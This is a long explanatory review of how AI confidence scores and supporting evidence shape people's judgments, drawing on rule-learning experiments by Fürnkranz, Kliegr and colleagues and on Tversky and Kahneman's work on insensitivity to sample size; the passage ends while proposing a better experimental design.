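# How displayed AI confidence scores affect plausibility judgments and the use of supporting evidence

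## What a confidence score says, and what counts as its supporting evidence

Many AI systems show a confidence score with their output, a number or verbal label that indicates how likely the output is to be correct. A program that predicts incomes may show "8 times out of 10", and a chatbot may end its answer with "90%" or "almost certain". Some systems also show supporting evidence for the output, such as a count of past cases, a set of retrieved documents or a paragraph of reasons written by a language model.

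The question of whether a score or its supporting evidence has more influence on people's judgment comes from research on machine-learned rules. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) drew on the psychological literature to predict that people would rely on a rule's confidence percentage and give too little weight to the number of cases behind it. They called for experiments to test this. Applying the prediction to other AI systems requires care, because "confidence" can mean several different quantities and people can ignore evidence in more than one way.

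### Rule confidence and support

A rule learner is a program that searches a table of past cases for regularities of the form "if these conditions hold, then so does this conclusion". For any one rule, let *a* be the number of past cases that meet both the conditions and the conclusion, *b* the number that meet the conditions but not the conclusion, and *N* the number of cases in the whole table. Then:

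- rule confidence = *a* / (*a* + *b*)
- support = *a* (absolute), or *a* / *N* (relative)
- coverage = *a* + *b*

Kliegr and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rules that predict a good rating for a film. Here is their example, adapted to a table of 1,000 films:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | release in 2006, English language | release in 2006, director John Smith |
| Coverage | 125 films | 11 films |
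| Support | 100 films (10%) | 10 films (1%) |
| Rule confidence | 80% | 91% |

Rule B has higher confidence than rule A but a tenth of the support. If two of John Smith's ten good films had flopped, rule B's confidence would be 73%. The same change among the English-language films would lower rule A's confidence from 80% to 78%.

A rule can also score high confidence by luck, because a rule learner tries many conditions and some will fit a handful of cases by accident. Suppose half of all films have good ratings, and the program tries 1,000 conditions that have no bearing on quality and cover 11 films each. About six of those conditions would still score 10 out of 11 or better. An irrelevant condition that covered 125 films would almost never score 100 out of 125 or better. This is why, as Kliegr and colleagues explain, rule learners usually output support as well as confidence.

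Still, preferring rule B is not necessarily a mistake. An analyst who knows almost nothing about films might add one imaginary good film and one imaginary bad film to each rule's record, as a mild correction for small numbers. Rule B would still lead, 85% to 80%. An analyst who has seen many promising directors fade might add five of each, which would put rule A ahead, 78% to 71%. To demonstrate an error, researchers therefore have to show that people's judgments move too little when the count changes, not just that people pick the higher percentage.

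In psychologists' terms, rule confidence is the *strength* of the evidence (how extreme it is) and support stands for its *weight* (how much of it there is). The tendency to judge by strength and neglect weight is called insensitivity to sample size. The rule-learning terms are easy to mix up. When Kliegr and colleagues reword their first rule as counts, they describe 100 films that match the conditions, 80 of them with good ratings, and give the support as 100. By their own definition, the support is 80 and the coverage is 100.

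### Scores that come without a case count

Most AI systems that people meet today do not output rules, and their scores have no such simple tally underneath.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, and its confidence score is usually the probability that it computes for the likeliest class. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used such a score in a task where people guessed from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They worded it as a frequency: the model's prediction was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". N was simply the probability multiplied by ten and rounded. The wording looks like a count, but nobody had counted ten similar people, and the message left open whether the training data held thousands of them or a few. (The probabilities were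 sound ones. Zhang and colleagues checked them against real outcomes and found a close match.)

With language models there is a further complication, since researchers can obtain a score either from the model's internal probabilities or by asking for one. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both methods. For the internal score, the model has to judge whether an answer is true or false, and the score is

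P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If the token "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The stated score is a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the model writes in response to a prompt, generating the number as it would any other text.

Chatbot users will mostly see stated confidence scores, because most commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside Gemma 3 27B, a model from their own employer, Google DeepMind. They found a signal that forms just after the answer and feeds the later confidence report. When they transplanted that signal from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence dropped. The signal also accounted for a good deal of variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.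 The stated number therefore has some basis inside the model, but that basis cannot be expressed as a count of cases, such as "10 of 11 cases".

Taking a confidence score from a model's internal token probabilities doesn't by itself make it more reliable, because the score depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt the model had originally answered. Users would therefore get a very different impression of the same answers depending on which score a designer chose to display.

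Confidence can also be expressed in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten labels for the model to choose from, each standing for a range, such as "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1.0. The model's reply contains only the label, so a reader without the key would have to guess the range. Hedges are a looser form. Under one of the prompts in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the model must express any uncertainty in the wording of the answer itself, without a separate score. A reader may well take a flat assertion, with neither number nor hedge, as a sign of complete confidence.

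All of these scores can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the outputs are correct. If a score is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outputs scored at 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. Kim and Kang measure it as the probability that a correct answer receives a higher score than a wrong one. A forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but would not separate rainy days from dry ones.

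### Two ways to ignore the evidence

The complaint that users "ignore the evidence" can refer to different behaviours. Someone comparing the film rules may read "91%, 10 of 11 films" and disregard how many films the percentage is based on, which is neglect of quantity. Someone using a fact-checking assistant may accept its verdict without opening the articles it retrieved.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a series of claims, each with an AI verdict, a percentage for the AI's certainty and two source documents that participants could click to open. Participants relied on the documents whether or not the AI was certain, which counts against the idea that people who see a percentage won't read the sources. The experiment did not test whether people neglect the quantity of evidence, because every claim came with two documents.

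The rule experiments have the opposite gap. One study in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) showed participants the counts under each rule but gave them no source documents to open. If they gave the counts little weight, that would not mean they would also leave a news article unread.

Reading the text that accompanies an AI's output verifies the output only if the text contains something to check it against. Source evidence (a document, a table, a scan) exists apart from the output and can contradict it. An explanation is text or highlighting that a system generates to justify an output, and it may add no facts. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how much such text can sway people. They took everyday questions, for instance where someone without a car might listen to talk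 radio in private, and had GPT-4o argue for or against a given answer such as "bedroom". The argument against was that many households share their bedrooms, which gives no new information about the person in the question. Yet arguments of this kind lowered the average rating of correct answers by more than a point on a five-point scale. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but, oddly, lowered those of correct ones, perhaps because people wonder why an obvious answer needs defending.

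### What the studies measure

The experiments also differ in what they record about people, and the word "persuasive" can hide the difference.

*Plausibility* is how convincing and acceptable a person finds an output, whether or not it is true. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They showed people pairs of rules, asked which was more plausible and how strongly, and told them they didn't need to check the facts. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which is whether people can apply a rule to new cases without mistakes. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days is easy to apply but implausible.

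*Belief* is the probability a person assigns to an output being true. Palta and colleagues' scale is also called a plausibility scale, but people use it to rate a single answer from "Impossible" to "Very Likely", so it is closer to a measure of belief than a choice between two rules is.

*Trust* is an attitude towards the system, and studies usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the research on this distinction and point out that either can occur without the other. A person may trust a system that merely agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on the AI more. The experts ranked higher on knowledge,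 while the AI had the social advantages. A trust questionnaire would have predicted these students' behaviour badly, though interviews cannot show how common this pattern is.

Reliance is also hard to measure, because a person who accepts the AI's answer might have given the same answer without it. An analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore uses only the 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and counts a switch to the AI's answer as reliance. Reliance is *appropriate* when people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

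Finally, *decision accuracy* is the share of people's final decisions that are right. Relying more on the AI doesn't necessarily improve it. Suppose a confidence score leads people to accept the AI's answer on ten yes-or-no questions where they would otherwise have given the opposite answer. If the AI is right on five of the ten, they gain five correct answers and lose five they would have had, so their accuracy doesn't change.

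When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, uncritical acceptance of its answers can look like a success. Zhang and colleagues make this point about an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. Every feature that Lai and Tan added to the display made people accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones, yet accuracy still rose. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The confidence score helped people trust the AI more in the cases where it was more reliable, but this did not improve their decisions, since knowing that the AI is unsure is of little use to someone who finds the same cases hard.

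## Why people may weigh a percentage more than the amount of data behind it

Kliegr and colleagues predicted that people would follow a rule's percentage and neglect its case count. They had no experiments on rules to go by and based the prediction on research into how people judge samples, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to publish in 1971. That research used problems about coins, urns and hospital births, and did not involve advice from a computer. Other possible explanations are that people take a confident source to be a competent one, or that they skip the evidence, sometimes rightly, because reading it takes effort.

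### Too much faith in small samples

Under the law of large numbers, a sample's average tends towards the average of its population as the sample grows. Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, a reprint of their 1971 paper, argued that people expect the same of samples that are far too small. They asked psychologists at two professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the probability that 10 more people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result by a one-tailed test. The median estimate was about 85%.

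The correct answer is slightly under one half. If the first experiment measured the effect exactly right, halving the number of people lowers the expected z by a factor of √2, from 2.23 to 1.58, and a one-tailed test at the usual 5% level needs 1.64. The experimenter would have needed about 29 new people for an 85% chance of success. Experience doesn't seem to correct the belief, even in people who use statistics for a living. Effectiviology's *The Law of Small Numbers* reproduces the 1971 paper's explanation that researchers who find a cause for every odd result seldom notice how often chance produces one.

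Students made a similar mistake when the problem spelled out the sample sizes. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described a town with two hospitals, with about 45 and 15 births a day, and asked which recorded more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the small hospital, with about 55 such days against 25, because small samples vary more around 50%. Only 21 of 95 students chose it, while 21 chose the large hospital and 53 thought the numbers would be about the same.

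Tversky and Kahneman explain such errors by *representativeness*, meaning that people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles the population it came from. A 60% share of boys is equally far from the expected 50% whether a group has 15 babies or 45, so the two results seem equally likely. *A Judgment of Representativeness* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) therefore predicted that sample size would have little or no effect on judgment. In one test, people thought the average height of a sample of men was equally likely to exceed six feet whether the sample contained 10, 100 or 1,000 men.

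People also make these errors when they are paid for accuracy. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) found this in two experiments, where people overestimated how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced and underestimated how reliably large samples come close to half heads.

### Strength and weight in the coin experiment

The hospital problem shows that people neglect sample size, but not by how much. Griffin and Tversky (2012; first published in 1992) measured this in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. The data below come from the manuscript of that paper, which Tversky (1990) enclosed with *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work.

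Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side it favoured. For each of twelve sets of results, they gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. The most accurate student would win $20.

Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses, gives the correct answers. The odds start even. A head is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After *h* heads and *t* tails:

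odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(*h* − *t*)

Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5³ = 3.375, or a probability of 3.375 / 4.375 = 0.77. Nineteen heads and fourteen tails give odds of 1.5⁵ = 7.59, or a probability of 0.88. Each tail cancels a head, so only the surplus of heads matters. Nineteen heads in 33 spins are therefore exactly as strong evidence as five heads in five spins.

| Heads / spins | Share of heads | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
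|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 4 / 5 | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 6 / 9 | 67% | 77% | 66.9% |
| 10 / 17 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 / 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 / 9 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 / 17 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 / 33 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students were much surer after three heads in three spins than after 19 in 33, although the second result was stronger evidence. They seem to have based their answers on the share of heads. In all ten sets that contained at least one tail, the median answer was within four percentage points of that share. Tversky and Griffin note that earlier research had already found that people gave the sample proportion when asked for a probability.

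To separate strength from weight, they split the surplus into two factors:

*h* − *t* = *n* × (*h* − *t*) / *n*

The number of spins, *n*, is the weight of the evidence, and (*h* − *t*) / *n* is its strength. Under Bayes' rule the two count equally, so doubling either one doubles the logarithm of the odds. In the manuscript, a regression on the students' median answers gave strength a coefficient of 1.0 and weight a coefficient of 0.17, which means that doubling the number of spins raised the log odds by only about an eighth. The published version gives the coefficients as 0.81 and 0.31, a ratio of nearly three to one instead of six to one, but a fresh regression on the printed medians reproduces the manuscript's figures. In both versions, sample size affected the students' answers far less than it should have.

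The same habit makes people overconfident when the evidence is strong but there is little of it, and underconfident when it is modest but plentiful. In this experiment, students' confidence was 8 points too high after three heads in three spins and 28 points too low after 19 heads in 33, so underconfidence was much the larger error. If AI users behave similarly, they may undervalue moderate scores based on a lot of data more than they overvalue extreme scores based on little.

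The coin result comes from only sixteen students and one imaginary coin, but Tversky and Kahneman report the same pattern with an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third another. Most people found 4 red balls out of 5 stronger evidence that the urn was mostly red than 12 out of 20, although the correct odds are 8 to 1 for the smaller draw and 16 to 1 for the larger.

Applying the coin example to machine-learned rules requires care. The coin has only two possible biases, but a rule's true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. How much weight the number of cases should get therefore depends on prior assumptions, as it did with the two film rules.

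People do not always overlook the amount of data. Tversky and Griffin describe a study by Kunda and Nisbett in which participants considered whether a schoolboy who had beaten another at spelling would do so again. In that study, 69% of participants expected a better prediction from twenty past tests than from one, but only 19% saw that the total over twenty future tests would be easier to predict than a single test. The cases behind an AI's score resemble the twenty past tests, so there is little reason to expect users to disregard them completely.

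When the evidence consists of documents, its weight depends on their quality as well as their number. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where the warmth of the letter is its strength and the credibility of the writer is its weight. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people grow more confident when several pieces of information agree, even though agreement is most common among pieces that repeat one another. Four articles supporting an AI's answer carry little more weight than one if they all copy the same press release.

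### Why a percentage is easy to use

Tversky's compatibility principle may also explain why a percentage in particular would have so much influence. According to this principle, people give information more weight when it comes in the same form as the answer they have to give. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky asked people to predict the 1987 market value of twelve companies from each company's 1986 market value in dollars and its rank by profit. Half answered in dollars and half with a rank. Those who answered in dollars gave the 1986 value twice as much relative weight as those who answered with a rank.

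Tversky offers two reasons. Converting information from one form to another takes effort and introduces errors, which reduces its influence. The form of the answer also draws attention to information in the same form. Someone who has to say how likely an AI's output is to be correct can copy a displayed "91%". To use "11 cases" as well, they would have to work out how eleven cases should affect a percentage, which most people have never learned to do. If the principle carries over to AI scores, the score should have a larger effect when people answer in per cent than when they choose between two outputs.

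### Confidence as a sign of competence

People who take advice often can't check what the adviser knows, so they go by how sure the adviser sounds. Researchers who study human advice call this the confidence heuristic. It is sensible when better-informed people speak with more confidence. Suppose half of all advisers are experts, who are right 90% of the time and sound sure 80% of the time. The rest guess between two options and sound sure 20% of the time. A confident adviser will then be right 82% of the time and a hesitant one 58%. But if the guessers learn to sound as sure as the experts, both figures become 70%, and confidence no longer helps the listener judge the advice.

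People's confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy. Tversky and Griffin had students who didn't know each other talk for five minutes, then predict their own moves and the other person's in a game for money. The students were about equally confident in both predictions, at 84% and 83%, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and only 68% of the time about the other person.

An adviser who neglects sample size can also pass the error on to a listener. Based on the coin data, someone who saw three heads in three spins would typically report 85% confidence, while someone who saw 19 heads in 33 spins would report 60%. A listener who took the higher figure as a sign of better knowledge would trust the adviser with the weaker evidence.

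According to the confidence heuristic, an AI program would seem more knowledgeable if it gave a high score or an answer without hedges, even if it displayed no evidence for people to neglect. The heuristic would also penalise justified uncertainty. A program that gives 55% on a finely balanced question may have used all the relevant information, yet seem less competent than one that gives 95%.

### The effort of checking

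A simpler explanation is that evidence takes time to read and a score seems to make the reading unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that the output is correct, *d* the chance that a check would expose an error if there is one, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose reading a source takes two minutes and exposes four errors in five, and an undetected error wastes half an hour. At a score of 90%, checking the source saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes on average, slightly more than the reading takes. At 95%, it saves only 1.2 minutes, so the check isn't worthwhile. A user who reads the sources for low-scoring outputs and skips them for high-scoring ones may therefore be using their time well.

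The calculation depends on the score being accurate. If outputs marked 95% are correct only 80% of the time, the check the user skipped would have saved 4.8 minutes.

Avoiding effort better explains why people leave a document unopened than why they neglect a case count, since a count printed beside the score takes only a second to read. Students in the coin study had all the numbers in front of them and could win a prize, yet they still gave the number of spins too little weight. But working out what a count implies also takes mental effort, so the two explanations overlap.

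### When ignoring the evidence is correct

Suppose a program applies Bayes' rule to the coin results and displays the probability that the coin favours heads. It would show 88% for 5 heads in 5 spins and 88% for 19 in 33. A user who then looks at the spins learns nothing more about which side the coin favours. In symbols, if *E* is all the evidence and the score is *s* = P(correct | *E*), then

P(correct | *s*, *E*) = *s*

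Such a score is *sufficient*, meaning that it already reflects everything in the evidence that bears on whether the output is correct. A user who discounted the five heads because "it's only five spins" would be mistaken, since the program has already accounted for the small sample.

If the program instead displays the share of heads, 100% and 58%, ignoring the number of spins becomes a serious error. Rule confidence is also a raw proportion. If a designer corrects it for small samples before displaying it, the case count becomes much less useful for judging a single prediction.

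A calibrated score can still leave out useful evidence. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but people can predict rain better by looking at the sky.

Even when a score is sufficient, users with extra knowledge may still need to see the evidence behind it. Some knowledge can be combined with the score alone. Someone who has watched six further spins, with four heads and two tails, can multiply the program's odds by 1.5² without seeing the earlier results. But users can apply knowledge about the evidence itself only if they can see that evidence. For example, a doctor has to look at a scan to notice that it belongs to the wrong patient.

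The amount of data also matters when deciding whether to wait for more. A success rate estimated from ten cases may change considerably after another ten, while one estimated from 1,000 cases will hardly change. It can therefore make sense to wait for more data on one output but act on another, even if both have the same well-corrected score.

Kliegr and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that biases often come from using a sound shortcut in the wrong setting. Judging by the proportion alone is a sound shortcut when all samples are the same size. Given five spins, the students correctly ranked five heads above four and four above three, with median answers of 92.5%, 80% and 60%. They went wrong when the samples differed in size, and the number of cases behind machine-learned rules usually varies from rule to rule.

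### What each account predicts

| Account | Effect of a higher score | Use of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to sample size | People find the output more convincing, even if few cases support it | A case count changes judgments too little, even when people read it |
| Compatibility | The effect is largest when people answer in per cent | A count has more influence when the answer doesn't have to be a percentage |
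| Confidence heuristic | People think better of the system as well as of the output | The effect appears with no evidence on display, and fades once confident outputs prove wrong |
| Cost of checking | People open fewer sources | Checking increases with the stakes and decreases with the effort; people use evidence that is easy to read |
| Sufficient score | Belief rises by the right amount | Ignoring the evidence does no harm unless the user has something to add |

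A higher rating for an output marked 91% than for one marked 80% is consistent with every explanation in the table. To test for insensitivity to sample size, researchers need to show participants the number of cases, as Fürnkranz and colleagues did in their test of machine-learned rules. To test the confidence heuristic, they need to show outputs without any evidence and ask about the system as well as the answer. To test whether the effort of checking matters, they need to record what people open. If someone reads a source that contradicts the output and still sides with the score, the effort of opening the source can't be the reason.

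Studies that measure reliance face a further difficulty, because people don't always act on a probability they believe. Tversky describes an experiment with Chip Heath on people who considered themselves expert in either football or politics but not both. Among bets with equal stated chances of winning, participants preferred to bet on their own predictions in their strong field, then on a lottery, and last on their own predictions in their weak field. Yet the lottery would have won about 70% of the time, and the predictions in their strong field only 60%. An expert might likewise accept that an AI's 70% is accurate and still follow their own hunch, and a study that measured only reliance would wrongly suggest that the expert didn't believe the score.

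## Experiments with machine-learned rules that show confidence and support

The claim that people follow a displayed confidence figure and neglect the number of cases behind it comes from a single set of online experiments. Kliegr (2017) first described them in his doctoral thesis, *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-based Machine Learning Models*. He and two co-authors presented them again in a 2018 preprint, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the final version, by Fürnkranz and colleagues, online in December 2019. The three texts therefore count as one piece of evidence. A first test of the prediction therefore already existed when the 2018 review called for experiments on rules. The experiments took place well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and participants compared rules on a screen, not answers from an assistant.

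### Why rules with few cases might seem convincing

A rule learner can often raise a rule's confidence by adding conditions, because a longer list of conditions can pick out a purer but smaller group of cases. Long rules therefore tend to have high confidence and low support, and an analyst who relies on confidence will tend to choose them. Rule-learning programs have a similar weakness, since they often favour very specific rules that fit a small part of the past data. Kliegr and colleagues conclude that leaving the final selection to a person may not help, because people are likely to overrate the same rules.

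Their review covers twenty biases, and several besides insensitivity to sample size could lead people to favour rules with few cases. One is the tendency to judge a narrow category more likely than a broader one that contains it. In an experiment they cite, participants read about a letter describing snowy mountains and clean streets, and about 75% thought it more likely to have come from Switzerland than from Europe, which is impossible because Switzerland is in Europe. A rule about Swiss cities might likewise seem more convincing than one about European cities, even though it is based on fewer cities.

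Readers can also misinterpret the word "and". At a party for "friends and colleagues", some guests are friends but not colleagues. Someone who reads "English-language films and films released in 2010" in the same way will wrongly think the second condition makes the rule cover more films rather than fewer.

Rule-learning software may add to the problem by displaying support as a percentage of the table. Earlier research found that people sometimes judge a sample by the share of the population it covers, although for large populations only the sample's absolute size matters. A rule with 1% support in a table of a million cases is supported by 10,000 cases, far more than the 100 that support a rule with 10% support in a table of 1,000.

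Kliegr and colleagues also expect people to neglect support because people tend to neglect base rates. This argument is weaker because support and base rates are different quantities. A base rate is how common an outcome is overall, such as the share of good films in the whole table. It matters when judging a rule, since 80% confidence is unimpressive if 79% of all films are good. But a user could overlook the base rate and still give support, the number of cases, its proper weight.

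### How participants judged the rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues mainly studied rule length. Computer scientists usually assume that shorter rules are easier to interpret, but the team suspected that people might find longer ones more convincing. They used rules learned from four tables, which covered traffic deaths in 146 countries, the quality of living in 230 cities, the ratings of 2,000 films and the edibility of 8,124 mushrooms. They chose topics that people would understand but not know well enough to tell which rules were true. For the first three tables, the rules' conditions came from an online database of categories, which led to some odd rules, such as one that predicted a low risk of traffic accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries that were also "States And Territories Established In 2006".

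Each question showed two rules, usually one short and one long, that predicted the same outcome. In one pair, the first rule predicted that a mushroom was edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The second rule's only condition was a smell of anise. Participants chose one of five answers, scored from +2 for a strong preference for Rule 1 to −2 for a strong preference for Rule 2, with 0 for no preference. A dictionary definition of "plausible", beginning with "seeming reasonable or probable", stayed on the screen.

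The scale measures which rule seemed better and by how much, not how believable either rule was, so a participant who found both absurd could still give a score of +2.

The participants were workers from the United States, Britain and Canada on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. They earned 7 cents per judgment. Fürnkranz and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record and removed anyone who finished a page in under three minutes. According to Kliegr, a page held five questions. Workers also had to get at least 70% right on test questions, some of which appeared unannounced during the main task. A typical test question showed the same rule twice with its conditions in a different order, so the correct answer was "no preference". These checks help exclude people who click at random, but they don't test whether someone understands what a case count means. The final data had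 2,958 judgments from 390 people that passed the checks.

### Longer rules, and the word "and"

To measure the relationship between rule length and plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares every judgment with every other. Let *C* be the number of comparisons in which the larger advantage in length goes with the stronger preference, and *D* the number in which it goes with the weaker one. Ignoring ties,

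τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the two orders are exactly opposite. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no relationship.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ for rule length | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
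| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | <0.001 |

Participants preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms but showed no clear preference for traffic or films. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules.

A second experiment tested whether people had misread "and". New participants answered extra quiz questions in which one rule could never apply because its conditions excluded each other. The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). Misreading "and" may therefore explain part of the preference. However, the harder quiz probably also screened out less careful workers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

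People's existing opinions also mattered. In a fourth experiment, other workers rated how strongly each condition pointed towards an outcome. For films, they considered an Oscar-winning supporting performance the best sign of a good rating and horror films from the 2000s the worst. Rules whose conditions were rated more relevant generally seemed more plausible, except in the traffic data. For cities, τ was 0.29 for the average relevance of a rule's conditions and 0.31 for its most relevant condition, which suggests that one convincing condition can make a whole rule seem plausible. A fifth experiment estimated familiarity from the number and importance of links to a topic's Wikipedia page and found no clear relationship with plausibility.

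### When participants could see the numbers

None of these participants saw how accurate a rule had been (its confidence) or how many cases it covered (its support). The third experiment added both figures. Fürnkranz and colleagues predicted that "confidence but not support will positively increase rule plausibility". They used only the film rules, where the two rules in a pair differed most in confidence and support. In the other topics, many rules had a confidence of 100%.

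A note under each rule gave the figures in plain sentences. In the published example, one rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings. 995 films met this condition, and the prediction was correct for 518 of them, or 52%. The other rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010. It covered 55 films and was correct for 29, or 53%.

Forty workers gave 160 judgments on the 32 pairs, five for each pair. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared these judgments with the 160 film judgments from the first experiment, in which workers had seen the same pairs without the figures.

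| | Figures hidden | Figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| τ for confidence | 0.00 (*p* = 0.938) | 0.24 (*p* < 0.001) |
| τ for support | −0.07 (*p* = 0.402) | −0.08 (*p* = 0.361) |

Participants tended to prefer the rule with the higher confidence percentage only when they could see the percentages, so the rules' wording cannot explain the preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that the displayed percentage caused it. They are probably right, although the experiment was not randomised. Participants chose which tasks to take up, and Kliegr reports that the tasks ran over several months and that the website could not stop people from joining more than one.

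The effect was moderate. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.24 would mean that the stronger preference matched the larger advantage in confidence in 62% of comparisons and the smaller one in 38%. As with the two film rules, preferring the higher percentage was not necessarily an error.

Support had no detectable effect. Fürnkranz and colleagues take this as evidence of insensitivity to sample size and write that participants "largely ignored" support. Kliegr also claims empirical evidence for this bias in the abstract of his thesis, but describes the evidence for four other biases as limited.

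### What the missing effect of support can mean

Kliegr's list of expected results gives "no effect" of support as the sign of insensitivity to sample size. This prediction was unusually easy to confirm, because small experiments often miss real effects. The fewer judgments he collected, the more likely he was to find no effect. The theory also doesn't require a complete absence of effect, since the students who judged coin spins gave the number of spins some weight.

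The experiment had low statistical power. The reported *p*-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.09, which puts the 95% confidence interval for support at about −0.25 to 0.09. Support is therefore unlikely to have had as strong a positive effect as confidence, but it may well have had a weak one. If the true correlation were 0.08, a third of the figure for confidence, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in seven. Even this estimate is optimistic because it treats all 160 judgments as independent, although each worker gave four on average and there were only 32 pairs to judge.

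The notes didn't explain that a percentage from 995 films is more reliable than one from 55. Workers who had never learned this may have read the counts carefully and seen no use for them. Technical vocabulary can't have been the problem, since the notes never used the word "support". Other workers may have understood the difference in reliability but thought it irrelevant to the question of which rule seemed more plausible, since only the percentage looks like a direct answer.

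In the published example, one rule covers 995 films and the other 55, but even 55 films give a fairly stable percentage. Suppose a cautious analyst adds ten imaginary good films and ten imaginary bad ones to each rule's record. The first rule then scores 528 out of 1,015 and the second 39 out of 75, both of which are 52.0%. The analyst would have no reason to prefer either rule, so a participant who ignored the counts would have judged the rules just as well.

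Very small counts may have been rare in the experiment. One of the two programs that produced the rules discarded any rule with support below 1%, which means fewer than 20 films in a set of 2,000. If most of the 32 pairs resembled the published pair, even a trained statistician's answers would have shown little correlation with support. Fürnkranz and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers can check how much the counts varied.

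Longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support. If the film pairs followed this pattern, anyone who preferred the higher percentage would often have picked the rule with fewer cases, which could cancel out a modest preference for larger counts. Fürnkranz and colleagues report a separate correlation for each measure, which cannot reveal this effect, but a regression that includes both measures could.

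Participants may have neglected the support counts, but the result does not establish this because the study had no standard for how much the counts should have mattered. The result also comes from one subject area and from crowdworkers, whereas analysts are the usual users of rule-learning software. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert participants and no psychologist to advise on the design, and they ask others to repeat the experiments in other subject areas.

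### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

A better test would vary confidence and the number of cases independently, measuring the number of cases by the rule's coverage rather than its support, because support rises whenever confidence does.

Suppose the researchers use three levels of confidence (60%, 80% and 90%) and three levels of coverage (10, 100 and 1,000 films), for nine combinations. They assign these to the rules at random, so that each rule appears with every combination and people's opinions about horror films or Oscars cancel out. Participants estimate the chance that a rule will be right about the next film.

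The correct estimate depends on what participants know about such rules in advance, so the researchers have to tell them. They could explain that the true success rates of these rules centre on 50%, with about two thirds of them between 35% and 65%. That is roughly equivalent to starting every rule with five imaginary successes and five imaginary failures:

estimate = (correct predictions + 5) / (films covered + 10)

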